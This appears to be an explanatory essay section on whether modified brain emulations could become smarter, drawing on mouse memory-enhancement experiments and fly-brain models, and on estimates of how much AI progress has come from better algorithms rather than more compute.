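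### Mice with better memories

The best-known of these experiments concerns the NMDA receptor, a protein at many synapses. It opens only if a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active, and it then lets in calcium, which triggers strengthening of the synapse. One of its components comes in different versions, including NR2A and NR2B. Receptors with NR2B pass current for longer, and the amount of NR2B falls as an animal grows up.

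*Both Genetic and Environmental Changes Can Enhance Learning and Memory* (Flinn, 2016) reviews two studies by Tang and colleagues, who suspected that adults remember less well than the young partly because they have less NR2B, a subunit of the NMDA receptor. In the first study, from 1999, they bred mice that made extra NR2B in the forebrain. Until the mice were ten days old, the current through their NMDA receptors was almost the same as in ordinary mice. By day 18 it had fallen in the ordinary mice but stayed higher in the altered ones. The altered mice also showed more long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in the strength of synapses after stimulation, which many neuroscientists think is a basis of memory.

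The altered mice did better on several kinds of memory test. Mice prefer to sniff unfamiliar objects, so a mouse that sniffs a new object more than an old one must remember the old one. Both groups passed this test after a day, but only the altered mice passed after three days. In another test, the mice received a shock while a tone played. Both groups froze equally at the shock itself, but the altered mice froze more than the ordinary mice when they returned to the same cage or heard the tone again an hour, a day and ten days later. They were also quicker to stop freezing once the shocks had stopped, so they weren't simply more fearful. In a third test, they found a hidden platform in a pool faster in the third and fourth sessions, after which the ordinary mice caught up.

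A later experiment indicates the size of the effect. Cui and colleagues, in *Forebrain NR2B Overexpression Facilitating the Prefrontal Cortex Long-Term Potentiation* (2011), used a T-shaped maze in which a mouse has to remember which arm it visited last and choose the other. The altered and ordinary mice did about equally well in training. After a one-minute delay, the altered mice chose correctly 75.1 per cent of the time and the ordinary mice 55.2 per cent. After three minutes, the altered mice chose correctly 63.5 per cent of the time and the ordinary mice 50 per cent, which is no better than chance.

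The finding has been repeated, but mostly by people connected with the original team. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic Enhancement of Memory and Long-Term Potentiation but Not CA1 Long-Term Depression*, found that rats with extra NR2B had better memory. Joe Tsien, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, also co-wrote this one and the T-maze study. Lee (2014), in *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice*, describes two experiments that provide more independent support. One group gave mice more of a protein that carries NR2B to the synapse, and another removed an enzyme that speeds up NR2B's breakdown. Both changes improved the mice's memory. The review *Enhancement of physiology via adaptive transcription* (2024) still lists extra NR2B among the changes that improve memory.

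Tang and colleagues' second experiment makes the gain look less impressive. They let ordinary and altered mice spend three hours a day for two weeks in a large box with tunnels, toys and a wheel. Afterwards, the ordinary mice did as well on the fear tests as the altered ones, and their NR2B had risen by 250 per cent. The altered mice did not improve further on those tests, but they did get better at recognising objects. *Differential effects of enrichment on learning and memory function* (2001) reports that they remembered an object for up to a week instead of three days. So part of the extra gene's benefit was making up for a dull cage, and two changes that each improve memory may achieve little more together than either does alone.

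The extra NR2B also had a drawback. Lee reports that the altered mice reacted normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice to inflammation that causes chronic pain, probably because the extra NR2B was also present in brain areas that process pain. Very similar changes to the receptor made memory worse. In *Molecular and Genetic Determinants of the NMDA Receptor* (2014), researchers replaced one end of NR2B with the corresponding piece of NR2A. The mice had stronger LTP than normal but poorer memories. The researchers' explanation is that memory also depends on weakening irrelevant synapses, which reduces background noise, and that these mice had lost some of that ability.

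Lee's review lists 47 genetic changes that improved memory in mice, but Lee also writes that most mutant mice have impaired brain function. One of the 47, the removal of a gene for a potassium channel, resembles Bostrom's suggestion about excitability. It made neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, easier to excite, and the mice improved in working memory, spatial memory and attention. Mice with too much of the same channel had poorer memory.

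A single quick test would be misleading for several of the other 46. Mice that made a protein called p25 for a short time learned better, but mice that went on making it learned worse. Another strain had a better memory for frightening places but had trouble learning the platform's new position when the experimenters moved it, and it preferred familiar objects to new ones. Measuring LTP would be a risky substitute for testing memory, since Lee lists 13 changes that strengthened LTP without improving memory, most of which made memory worse.

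In *Forebrain engraftment by human glial progenitor cells enhances synaptic plasticity and learning* (2013), Han and colleagues changed a different part of the brain, the glia, which are brain cells other than neurons. One type, the astrocyte, is larger and more complex in humans than in mice. The researchers injected immature human glia into newborn mice whose immune systems were too weak to reject them. The cells spread through the brain and matured, and calcium signals travelled through them three times as fast as through the mouse cells. The mice had much stronger LTP and did better in a maze, in remembering where objects had been and in two kinds of fear conditioning. Mice that received mouse glia instead showed no improvement, so the injection alone can't explain the result.

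A later experiment suggests that human glia may change how mice respond to stress, which could change the results of fear tests without improving memory. That wouldn't explain the results of Han and colleagues' object test, however. In *Human PSEN1 Mutant Glia Improve Spatial Learning and Memory in Aged Mice* (2022), Jäntti, Oksanen and colleagues put mice in a container of water they couldn't leave. Over four minutes, males with healthy human glia floated without moving for an average of 63 seconds, compared with 138 seconds for males injected only with salt solution. Scientists now regard floating as a way of coping with stress. In old age, mice whose human glia carried a mutation that causes Alzheimer's disease had better spatial memory than mice with healthy human glia. But this experiment isn't directly comparable with Han and colleagues', because few of the human cells became astrocytes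 and the memory tests didn't include mice without human cells.

The animal evidence supports the idea that a small change to a brain can noticeably improve its memory, but it is weaker evidence that such changes could make a human emulation more intelligent. The tests measured how well mice remember shocks, objects and places, and the gains came with side effects that often did not show up in the first tests.

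### Why evolution hadn't already made the change

If one extra gene improves memory, it is odd that mice didn't evolve it. Bostrom and Sandberg (2009), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, called this puzzle the evolutionary optimality challenge and proposed it as a test for enhancements. Anyone who suggests one should be able to explain why evolution has not produced it.

There are three possible reasons why evolution has not already made a given improvement to the brain. The trade-offs may have changed since the trait evolved. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which mattered a great deal when food was scarce and matters much less now. The improvement may also have made people wiser or happier without helping them leave more descendants, which is what evolution favours. Finally, evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, because the organisms at every intermediate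 step have to survive and reproduce.

Extra NR2B may not pass the test very well, because greater sensitivity to chronic pain could cancel its benefits in the wild. The experiment with the box of toys also suggests that the gene may have less to add in a wild mouse, since living among tunnels and unfamiliar objects may already raise its NR2B.

Hanson used a similar argument against Shulman's idea of selecting emulations for extreme loyalty to their group. He wrote in Overcoming Bias that evolution and culture have long been shaping people to work in loyal teams, so pushing loyalty much further would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

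An emulation is free of some limits that constrained the evolution of the brain. It has no skull that must fit through a birth canal, and a change that caused chronic pain might be acceptable if another change could switch the pain off. But an improvement that did not evolve because it used too much energy might require the emulation's owner to buy more hardware. Extra neurons, for example, would need memory and processors instead of food.

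### Hanson's limited set of tweaks

Hanson doubted that anyone could improve emulations much. In *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by emulations, or "ems", Hanson assumed that brains would still be poorly understood when emulation arrived, so nobody could usefully reorganise an em beyond a few small adjustments. Hanson told the science writer John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that an emulation's builders need to know only how each type of brain cell processes signals, not why the whole arrangement produces thought. That makes a brain easier to copy, but it also means its builders wouldn't know how to redesign it.

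In *Critical take on The Age of Em*, a mailing-list exchange with Rafal Smigrodzki, Hanson (2016) compared the brain to old financial software that survives only as object code. Programmers write source code with meaningful names and explanatory comments, and a computer translates it into object code, a long series of machine instructions with no explanations. An engineer would find it very hard to derive a clean general version from dozens of such programs that do similar jobs. Hanson thought extracting a generic mind from a set of scanned brains would be the same sort of task.

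Smigrodzki replied that brains consist of distinct modules and that whole scientific disciplines exist to describe them, whereas the old programs come with no description. Somebody had to write every detail of a financial program, but a brain organises itself by applying a fairly small number of principles to what it experiences, so an engineer would need to understand only those principles. Smigrodzki also pointed to devices that read signals from the brain through a few hundred electrodes and use them to move a limb. These devices work even though their access to the brain is very crude and they bypass the cerebellum and the spinal cord. With an emulation, engineers could read the state of every cell, so they might keep a person's most important memories and attitudes and clear out the rest.

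Hanson was not persuaded, because plenty of ordinary software also learns from data and its object code is still hard to understand. Nobody knows that brains are more modular than typical programs, or that they rely on only a few principles without needing many other details. The electrodes were a single piece of evidence, and Hanson thought that expecting brains to be much easier to modify "sounds like wishful thinking". Hanson also asked whether anyone could make an old software system young again. Programmers try to reorganise old code, with limited success, and *The Age of Em* predicts that emulations will likewise grow inflexible and have to retire after a few centuries of experience.

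Hanson is more convincing about access, because an engineer could read every cell's state without knowing what the states mean. Anyone can read all the weights of a downloadable AI model, but researchers still can't explain what most of them do. Smigrodzki's point about self-organisation is stronger. If a brain's learning rules are simple, somebody could improve them without understanding everything the brain has learned, and the NR2B experiment changed a learning rule in roughly this way. Lee writes that it isn't clear which stage of memory most of the 47 changes improved, so biologists found the changes useful before they fully understood them.

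Even a limited set of tweaks could add up to a large improvement. One of Hanson's scenarios assumes a thousand useful ones. If each raised an emulation's output by 1 per cent and the gains multiplied, the total increase would be about 21,000-fold. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be only 2.7-fold. The gains might not multiply, because some tweaks would overlap in their effects, as the extra gene and the box of toys did on the fear tests. How much tweaks matter therefore depends less on how many there are than on how well they combine, which nobody can test on a human brain.

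### Whether emulation is an extendible method

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked whether emulation could lead to machines more intelligent than people. He defined an extendible method as one that its users can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since improving how people have sex doesn't make their children more intelligent. Machine learning is probably extendible, since its users can improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

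Chalmers thought emulation was not obviously extendible to greater than human intelligence. Once an emulation behaves like the original brain, a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. Faster hardware doesn't make it more intelligent either, because Chalmers, like Hutter, treated speed and intelligence as separate. But he allowed that researchers might modify emulated brains to make them more intelligent, or learn enough from them to build better minds by another method. He considered software the main obstacle to human-level AI. Emulation avoids this obstacle at first because the brain scan supplies the software, but researchers would face it when they tried to make a mind more intelligent than the original.

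Shulman's procedure is one way of going further. It creates variants, tests them and builds the next generation from the best. This is a kind of artificial evolution, which Chalmers listed among the methods that are probably extendible. Emulation would supply only the starting point. Whether emulation and evolution together can be extended very far depends on whether useful changes remain to be found after each round.

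Chalmers also said this approach could fail if human brains are at a local maximum, where every small change makes them worse and only a large redesign would improve them. A search that tests one change at a time can't get past such a point. He did not find it very plausible that brains are at one, and the improved mice are slight evidence against it, at least for memory in laboratory mice.

### From the fruit fly to the human brain

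Nobody can yet try any of this on a human emulation, but researchers have run a model of a much smaller brain. In *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues started from a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million connections. They gave every neuron the same simple integrate-and-fire equations and used its likely chemical messenger to decide whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to.

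They then activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons. The activity spread to other neurons, including those that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed, and the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to sweet tastes in real flies. The researchers could also activate or silence chosen neurons in the model and check the predictions by using light to activate the same neurons in living flies. This is a small version of altering a copy and testing it, although they did it to find out what the neurons do, not to make the fly better at feeding.

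*NeuroMechFly v2* (2024), by Wang-Chen and colleagues, describes a simulated fly that walks, sees and smells in a virtual world. In one demonstration, it used a model of the visual system based on a real fly's wiring to follow another fly. Engineers designed the programs that moved its legs, so it wasn't an emulation of a whole fly.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* divides the remaining work into recording the activity of neurons, mapping their wiring, and building models that run and control a body. A wiring map alone isn't enough, because it shows which neurons connect but not exactly how each behaves. The human brain also has several hundred thousand times as many neurons as the fly model. The connections in Shiu and colleagues' model have fixed strengths, so it can't learn. A fly model would need rules for changing its synapses before anyone could give it the kind of memory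 test the mice took.

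## How much AI progress has come from better algorithms

Nobody has a human emulation to improve, but developers have been improving AI models for years. They have usually changed the hardware and the algorithms together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. Separating the two is easier with ordinary software, because someone can run an old program on a new machine.

### From 82 years to one minute

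One example is a production-planning benchmark that the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology described in 2010. Production planning means working out how much of each product a company should make, given limits on materials, machines and time. Solving the benchmark would have taken 82 years with the computers and programs of 1988, but took about a minute in 2003.

Over the 15 years, algorithms became about 43,000 times faster and hardware about 1,000 times faster, so algorithms accounted for 61 per cent of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. On average, better algorithms doubled the speed each year, while better hardware multiplied it by about 1.6.

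One benchmark may not be typical. The council wanted to illustrate how much algorithms can matter, so it had reason to choose a problem on which they had improved. For finding a name in an alphabetical list, for example, all the progress since 1988 would have come from hardware, because programmers already knew binary search and no method can do much better. Even for planning, the share of progress due to algorithms probably depends on the size of the problem, because better methods often save the most time on the largest ones.

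A planning problem also has an exact solution, so the old and new programs did the same job. Researchers comparing language models first have to decide when one is as good as another, because no two perform exactly alike.

### Estimates from published models

The clearest test of algorithmic progress in language models would be to train one with 2012 methods and 2023 compute. Companies have little reason to spend millions of dollars on an obsolete method, so researchers mostly work with models trained for other purposes. For each model they need a release date, a measure of capability and an estimate of its training compute. Companies often keep this last figure secret, and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years.

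Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways of using such data. One is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draw a line through them. If one model needed 10^24 FLOP and another needed 10^23 two years later, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or 3.2-fold a year. The results can be absurd when each line has only a few models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply that the requirement falls about fivefold a month, or roughly 244-million-fold a year.

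The alternative is to fit one equation for capability, compute and time to all the models at once. In 2024, Ho and colleagues did this using a scaling law in which a model's parameters and data count for more each year. By their estimate, algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a rate that other researchers usually quote as threefold a year. Measured in factors of ten, algorithms contributed 4.3 and growth in the compute used for the largest training runs contributed about seven, so software's share of the total was 38 per cent.

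Using more recent data, Epoch AI gives that estimate a 95 per cent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The essay's author, who also worked on the 2024 paper, says the equation rests on a weak assumption, that the quality of algorithms depends only on the date, as if every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, some of the benefit of those methods will be wrongly attributed to compute. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, argued that the assumption could make the estimate much too low or much too high, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

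Other figures seem to support threefold a year, but they describe different quantities, which could grow at similar rates by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them by how long it takes for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve. Epoch AI's figure is eight months, for the training compute needed to predict text. *The Price of Progress* measured what customers pay to run a finished model, and its threefold estimate implies seven and a half months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an informed guess of fourfold a year, which implies six months.

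### Sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced text prediction with a capability index, a single score estimated from many benchmarks. Each model gets a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the model's expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Because many models take overlapping sets of tests, the equation can put two models on one scale even if they never took the same test. The researchers fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

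They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, so that only the compute differed. The average over three families of Llama models was 0.168, which means that ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving that improvement with compute alone would have taken exp(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given capability was falling about sixfold a year.

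The estimate depends heavily on k, which measures how much capability rises with compute. The lower k is, the more of the improvement must come from better methods. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of about fourfold a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about twentyfold. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and were more suspicious of the higher estimate. Each family had only four models, all from one company, so the choice between these estimates rests on very few models. The full range of estimates runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

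On the index, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, and the researchers estimate that it would have risen by about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. Better methods would then account for roughly half of the gain. The range for the fixed-compute figure is 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

The most capable models aren't always the most efficient, because a developer can make up for mediocre methods with a larger budget. When the researchers instead tracked the models with the highest b at each date, the yearly gain rose to about ninefold.

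### Why catching up is faster

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found much faster progress by measuring how quickly the training compute other developers need to match an existing capability falls. Scher fitted a separate trend line for each level of capability, using models from 2023 to 2025. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average weighted towards the lines Scher trusted most. Taking other evidence into account, Scher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

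Later developers have advantages that the first developer lacked. They know that the goal is achievable, and they can often train on the first model's output. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities and took 3 per cent of the compute used to train the teacher. That is a thirtyfold gain in efficiency if only the student's training is counted, but there is no gain once the teacher's training is included. A developer at the frontier could not use this method to get ahead, because there would be no better model to copy.

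The line for each capability also starts with the first model to reach it, and some of those models were trained inefficiently. Suppose one developer reaches a new level with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, when a competitor could already have done it with 10^26. If the competitor does so a year later, the line shows a fourfold improvement in algorithms, although no one's methods have improved. Critics suspected that two large models, Grok 3 and the biggest Llama 3.1, had inflated Scher's result in this way. Leaving both out lowers the weighted average from 57-fold to 44-fold and does not change the median, so they explain only part of the difference from the other estimates.

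Newer models may also look efficient because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, or because they reason for longer before answering. Longer reasoning can let a model reach a given score with less training compute, but it uses more inference compute on every question. Catch-up rates are therefore more useful for predicting how soon a capability will become cheap and widespread than for explaining what advanced the frontier.

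### Better data

If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would improve a millionfold in six years, about the interval between OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds such a gain hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models are built in rather similar ways. Some of the gain may come from improvements that help more at larger scale, and some probably comes from better data. Developers used to train models on whatever text they could collect from the web. Now they filter it, choose the mixture of subjects and add text that other models have written for the purpose. Surge AI, a supplier of training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

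Better data count as software here, so the estimates may be about right for software but overstate the contribution of algorithms themselves. None of the estimates can reliably separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data.

Algorithmic progress can also be estimated by comparing just two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this pair. Including post-training, the essay's overall guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

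The table converts the yearly rates into shares, assuming that training compute grows 3.75-fold a year. This is the combined effect of cheaper chips and higher spending in the figures that Genewein and colleagues compiled.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Software's share of progress | Share over the estimate's whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 45% | 23–76% |
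| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 58% | 0–75% |
| Epoch AI, including post-training | 10-fold | 64% | 34–75% |
| Scher, catching up | 20-fold | 69% | 34–80% |

On a logarithmic scale, even large disagreements about how fast algorithmic efficiency grows change software's share of progress only modestly. Raising the estimate from threefold to twentyfold raises that share from slightly under half to slightly over two thirds. The share depends just as much on how fast compute grows, and outsiders are often wrong about that too.

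### Anthropic's training runs

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

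The limit of 10^26 operations allows a rough estimate of software's share of progress. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A Claude model from 2026 that stayed under 10^26 used at most five times as much. If efficiency improved by only threefold a year, three years would contribute a factor of 27, and software's share would be at least 67 per cent. At sixfold a year it would be at least 77 per cent. The comparison uses models from two companies and relies on an outside estimate for one of them, but the estimate for GPT-4 would have to be several times too high for compute to have contributed more than software.

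Outsiders who overestimate a recent model's compute will underestimate its efficiency. In the *Rosetta Stone* equation, crediting a model with three times its true compute lowers its b by 0.18, which is more than half a year's estimated progress. Such overestimates make the yearly gain look too small if they are larger for recent models than for older ones.

Kaplan's statement is the best evidence that software has recently been the larger factor, because he has seen the numbers. But it covers only one company and only the compute that went into finished models. Researchers also need compute for experiments to discover better methods, and Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory could train an excellent model on modest hardware after using far more hardware to work out how.

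### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a different kind of record, showing how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed tracking how well models predict. He argued that training a model to predict a very large body of data is the most important process in modern AI, and that most other techniques harness the intelligence this produces.

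The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, averaged over the whole text. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the three values are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is 0.34. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss measures prediction, not success at any task.

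Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss, leaving out a model that OpenAI lists only as internal. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

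Scaling laws predict a slowdown if compute grows at a steady rate. For example, if each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of a model's remaining avoidable loss, an avoidable loss that starts at 1 falls by 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081. So OpenAI must have changed something in 2026. It may have found better algorithms or better data, but it may also have increased its compute much faster than before.

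### What a falling loss can't separate

The loss record doesn't give the compute behind each model, and without it nobody can calculate how much the algorithms improved. Suppose a new model's loss is as low as the old methods would have reached with 100 times the previous model's compute. If OpenAI used 100 times as much, better methods contributed nothing. If it used the same amount or less, they contributed at least a factor of 100, and if it used ten times as much, methods and compute each contributed a factor of ten. The model would appear at the same point on the graph in all three cases. Raschka asked for the same graph with training compute in place of dates, which would largely solve the problem.

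In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offered an explanation that doesn't require a sudden improvement in algorithms. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Once it fixed the problem, it applied the research accumulated over those years in a model from about March 2026, and used the extra compute it had acquired for several larger training runs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the March model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw didn't claim to know that this was the full explanation, but thought METR should have treated it as the default.

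If gw is right, the steep line after February 2026 reflects a backlog of ordinary research and a delayed increase in hardware, and neither can continue at that pace once OpenAI has caught up. The average since 2022 would then be a better guide to the long-run rate. Calculated from METR's two rates, that average is a little under 0.05 a year, about double the old rate rather than seven times it.

Data are just as hard to separate from algorithms. The test consists of code, so a model trained on a larger proportion of code could have a lower loss on the test without predicting other text any better. Raschka expects some of the gains from pretraining to come from decisions such as how much code to include.

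The early part of the curve is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage of code has 250 tokens and a model's loss is 0.40 per token, for a total of 100. If the new system divides the passage into 200 longer tokens and the model predicts it equally well, the total is still 100 but the loss per token is 0.50. An uncorrected change like this could hide real progress before 2026, but it could not explain the later fall unless OpenAI had changed its tokens again.

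OpenAI acknowledged that the test text is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thought possible but unlikely.

Even an accurate loss curve would miss part of what software does for a model. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have nearly the same loss, yet the *Rosetta Stone* index puts even the earlier GPT-5 far above GPT-4. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years to post-training and the change to reasoning models. For 2026, the loss record also shows a break in the trend that does not appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the *Rosetta Stone* method. To explain the gap between the two kinds of measure, METR researchers hypothesized in December that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, according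 to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll.

So the loss record is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence about why. Kaplan names algorithms as the main cause of progress, but at a different company. Concluding that algorithms also caused OpenAI's acceleration would require OpenAI's compute figures.

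Much smaller models allow a cleaner measurement. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers try to train a language model of a fixed size to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. Every record-setting entry is fully documented, so anyone can see which change saved the time, as with the production-planning benchmark. But the competition's models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and a method that saves time on them may save more, less or no time on a model that takes 10^26 operations to train.

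## Whether better algorithms work without more hardware

A new training method can help a large model far more than a small one. Developers found most of today's methods while their compute was growing several-fold a year, so the gains they measured may overstate what better algorithms would have achieved on fixed hardware.

### Two loss curves

Until about 2017, many of the best language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. The Transformer, which replaced them, uses attention to compare each token directly with the earlier ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025).

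They estimated that no model could get its loss on their text below about 1.9. The rest, the avoidable loss, fell as training compute C grew:

LSTM: 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: 86.2 / C^0.093

On a graph of avoidable loss against compute with logarithmic scales, LSTMs and Transformers both follow straight lines, and the Transformers' line is steeper. Ten times the compute removes 14 per cent of an LSTM's avoidable loss and 19 per cent of a Transformer's.

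The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match the new one. With two slopes, this gain is a function of compute, f(C). A Transformer trained with C/f(C) operations does as well as an LSTM trained with C. Setting the two losses equal and solving for f gives roughly

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200,

where 0.28 is 1 − 0.067/0.093.

| Training compute (FLOP) | LSTM's avoidable loss | Transformer's avoidable loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
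|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 7 |
| 10^18 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 26 |
| 10^20 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 94 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 340 |

The Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers report gains of 7.9 and 29 at two levels of loss, and about 77 at 2017 compute levels. If two methods' curves have the same exponent, the gain f(C) is constant, and one test that uses little compute is enough to measure it at every scale.

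### Testing one change at a time

The Transformer has also changed since 2017. The MIT researchers ran ablations on a tiny Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each one, they swapped a newer component for an older version and measured the extra compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Newer component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after | Keeps signals inside the network at a steady size | 1.87 |
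| AdamW optimiser | Sets how far each weight moves after a batch of text | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation | Shapes the output of each artificial neuron | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | Shrinks the adjustments as training goes on | Under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from individual algorithmic improvements overstates their combined effect. When the researchers put back four old components at once, they expected to need 3.55 times as much compute but needed only 1.33 times as much. From the LSTM to a modern Transformer, the individual gains multiply to 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, so the swap would exaggerate how much better modern engines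 are.

The four newer components also barely changed the scaling exponent, which was 0.089 for the Transformer without them and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. Their combined gain should therefore stay small at larger scales.

### Reconstructing a 3,360-fold gain

Small-scale gains leave most of the estimated progress unexplained. The researchers multiplied their 7.9 by published estimates for three changes they couldn't easily test: 2 for mixture-of-experts models (which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token), 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. The result is about 76, far below the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

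Scale-dependence can explain much of the difference. The researchers extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the level the trend for notable models had reached by 2023. At that level, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352.

A second scale-dependent change concerned how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and other researchers recommended spending most of any extra compute on model size. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, which became known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By the formulas in the MIT paper, a developer with 1.3 × 10^22 operations would have trained a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens under the old rule, and one with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens under the new rule. The new rule gives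 a 3.7-fold efficiency gain at that scale, but no gain at 10^19 operations.

Together, the two scale-dependent changes improve efficiency about 1,300-fold. All the other changes, including mixture of experts, multiply that by only 2.6, for a total of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88 per cent of the gain, and the Transformer alone makes up 72 per cent.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train, about 1/65,000 of the 2023 level. Small errors in the slopes therefore become large errors in the total. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 per cent wider or narrower, with the losses at 10^16 operations unchanged, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

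The LSTM's slope may also be too shallow. Engineers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but the researchers found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 rule. The growth of the Transformer's advantage is more certain than the size of that advantage in 2023, because the growth already appears in or near the range the researchers tested. In their sensitivity tests, the two scale-dependent changes always accounted for most of the total.

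### What frozen hardware would have cost

If most of the gain came from methods that improve with scale, much of the measured progress would not have happened had hardware stayed the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that, at 10^16 operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only about a 20-fold gain. Ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would have produced a 32-fold gain.

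Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* makes a similar comparison using an earlier version of the MIT paper. Algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed fixed at 10^18 operations. It would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer, so a developer who already had Transformers and could not get more compute would have gained far less.

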